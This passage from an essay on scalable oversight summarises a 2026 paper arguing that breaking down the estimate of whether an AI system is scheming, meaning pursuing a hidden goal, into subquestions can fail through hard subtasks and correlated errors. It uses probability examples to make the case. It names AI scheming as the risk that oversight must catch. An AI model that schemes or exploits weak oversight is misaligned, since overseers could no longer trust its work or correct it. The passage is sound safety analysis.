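Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation and ignored disagreement. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed. Participants couldn't have discovered this because they received no outcome feedback. Outside the experiment, disagreement may well be a useful warning, and a fixed rule could send those cases to a second rater.

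The same model also gave both verdicts, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts would be. If the model overvalues a certain make of car, it may do so both when given the photographs and when given the specifications.

### Subtasks that remain hard

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that shared errors of this kind are a serious problem for scalable oversight. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. People would eventually need an overall estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Nobody can check this estimate directly, so one proposal is to divide it into smaller questions that people can judge.

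Their first objection is that some of the smaller questions will still be hard. For instance, a person might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a more capable one. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could make the overall estimate wrong too.

The second objection applies even when people judge each piece of evidence correctly. Suppose the chance of scheming is initially 50%, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, they multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend entirely on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one study. In that case, the odds of safety only double, and the chance of scheming is still about 33%.

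Bowkis and colleagues expect such links to be common, because AI agents may share training data, researchers share methods and human reviewers share biases. The links can also be hard to find, because a group of studies can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. Similarly, if any of six switches can turn a light on or off, knowing the positions of five doesn't tell you whether the light is on. They think existing methods, including debate between AI systems, don't adequately handle these links when recombining the parts.

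Shared errors can even help when a good plan has to pass every check, because fewer verdicts are wrong when the mistakes fall on the same plans. They do harm when several checks are meant to catch each other's mistakes. Three raters might each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that the last train runs after midnight. All three will be wrong on only one plan in a thousand if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if they all use the same outdated timetable.

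Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless accept that dividing a task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. This is a fair reply to the first objection, since a hard subtask may still be easier than the whole question. But easier parts may not be enough when the verdict depends on every one of them. The rater who got each of ten checks right 95% of the time approved only 60% of good plans. If the same rater would approve 70% when judging them whole, dividing the judgement makes the verdicts worse, and each check would have to be about 96.5% accurate to match that rate.

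It is still unclear how often the parts of safety research are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on problems that are hard for non-experts but checkable by experts, including problems with correlated uncertainties.
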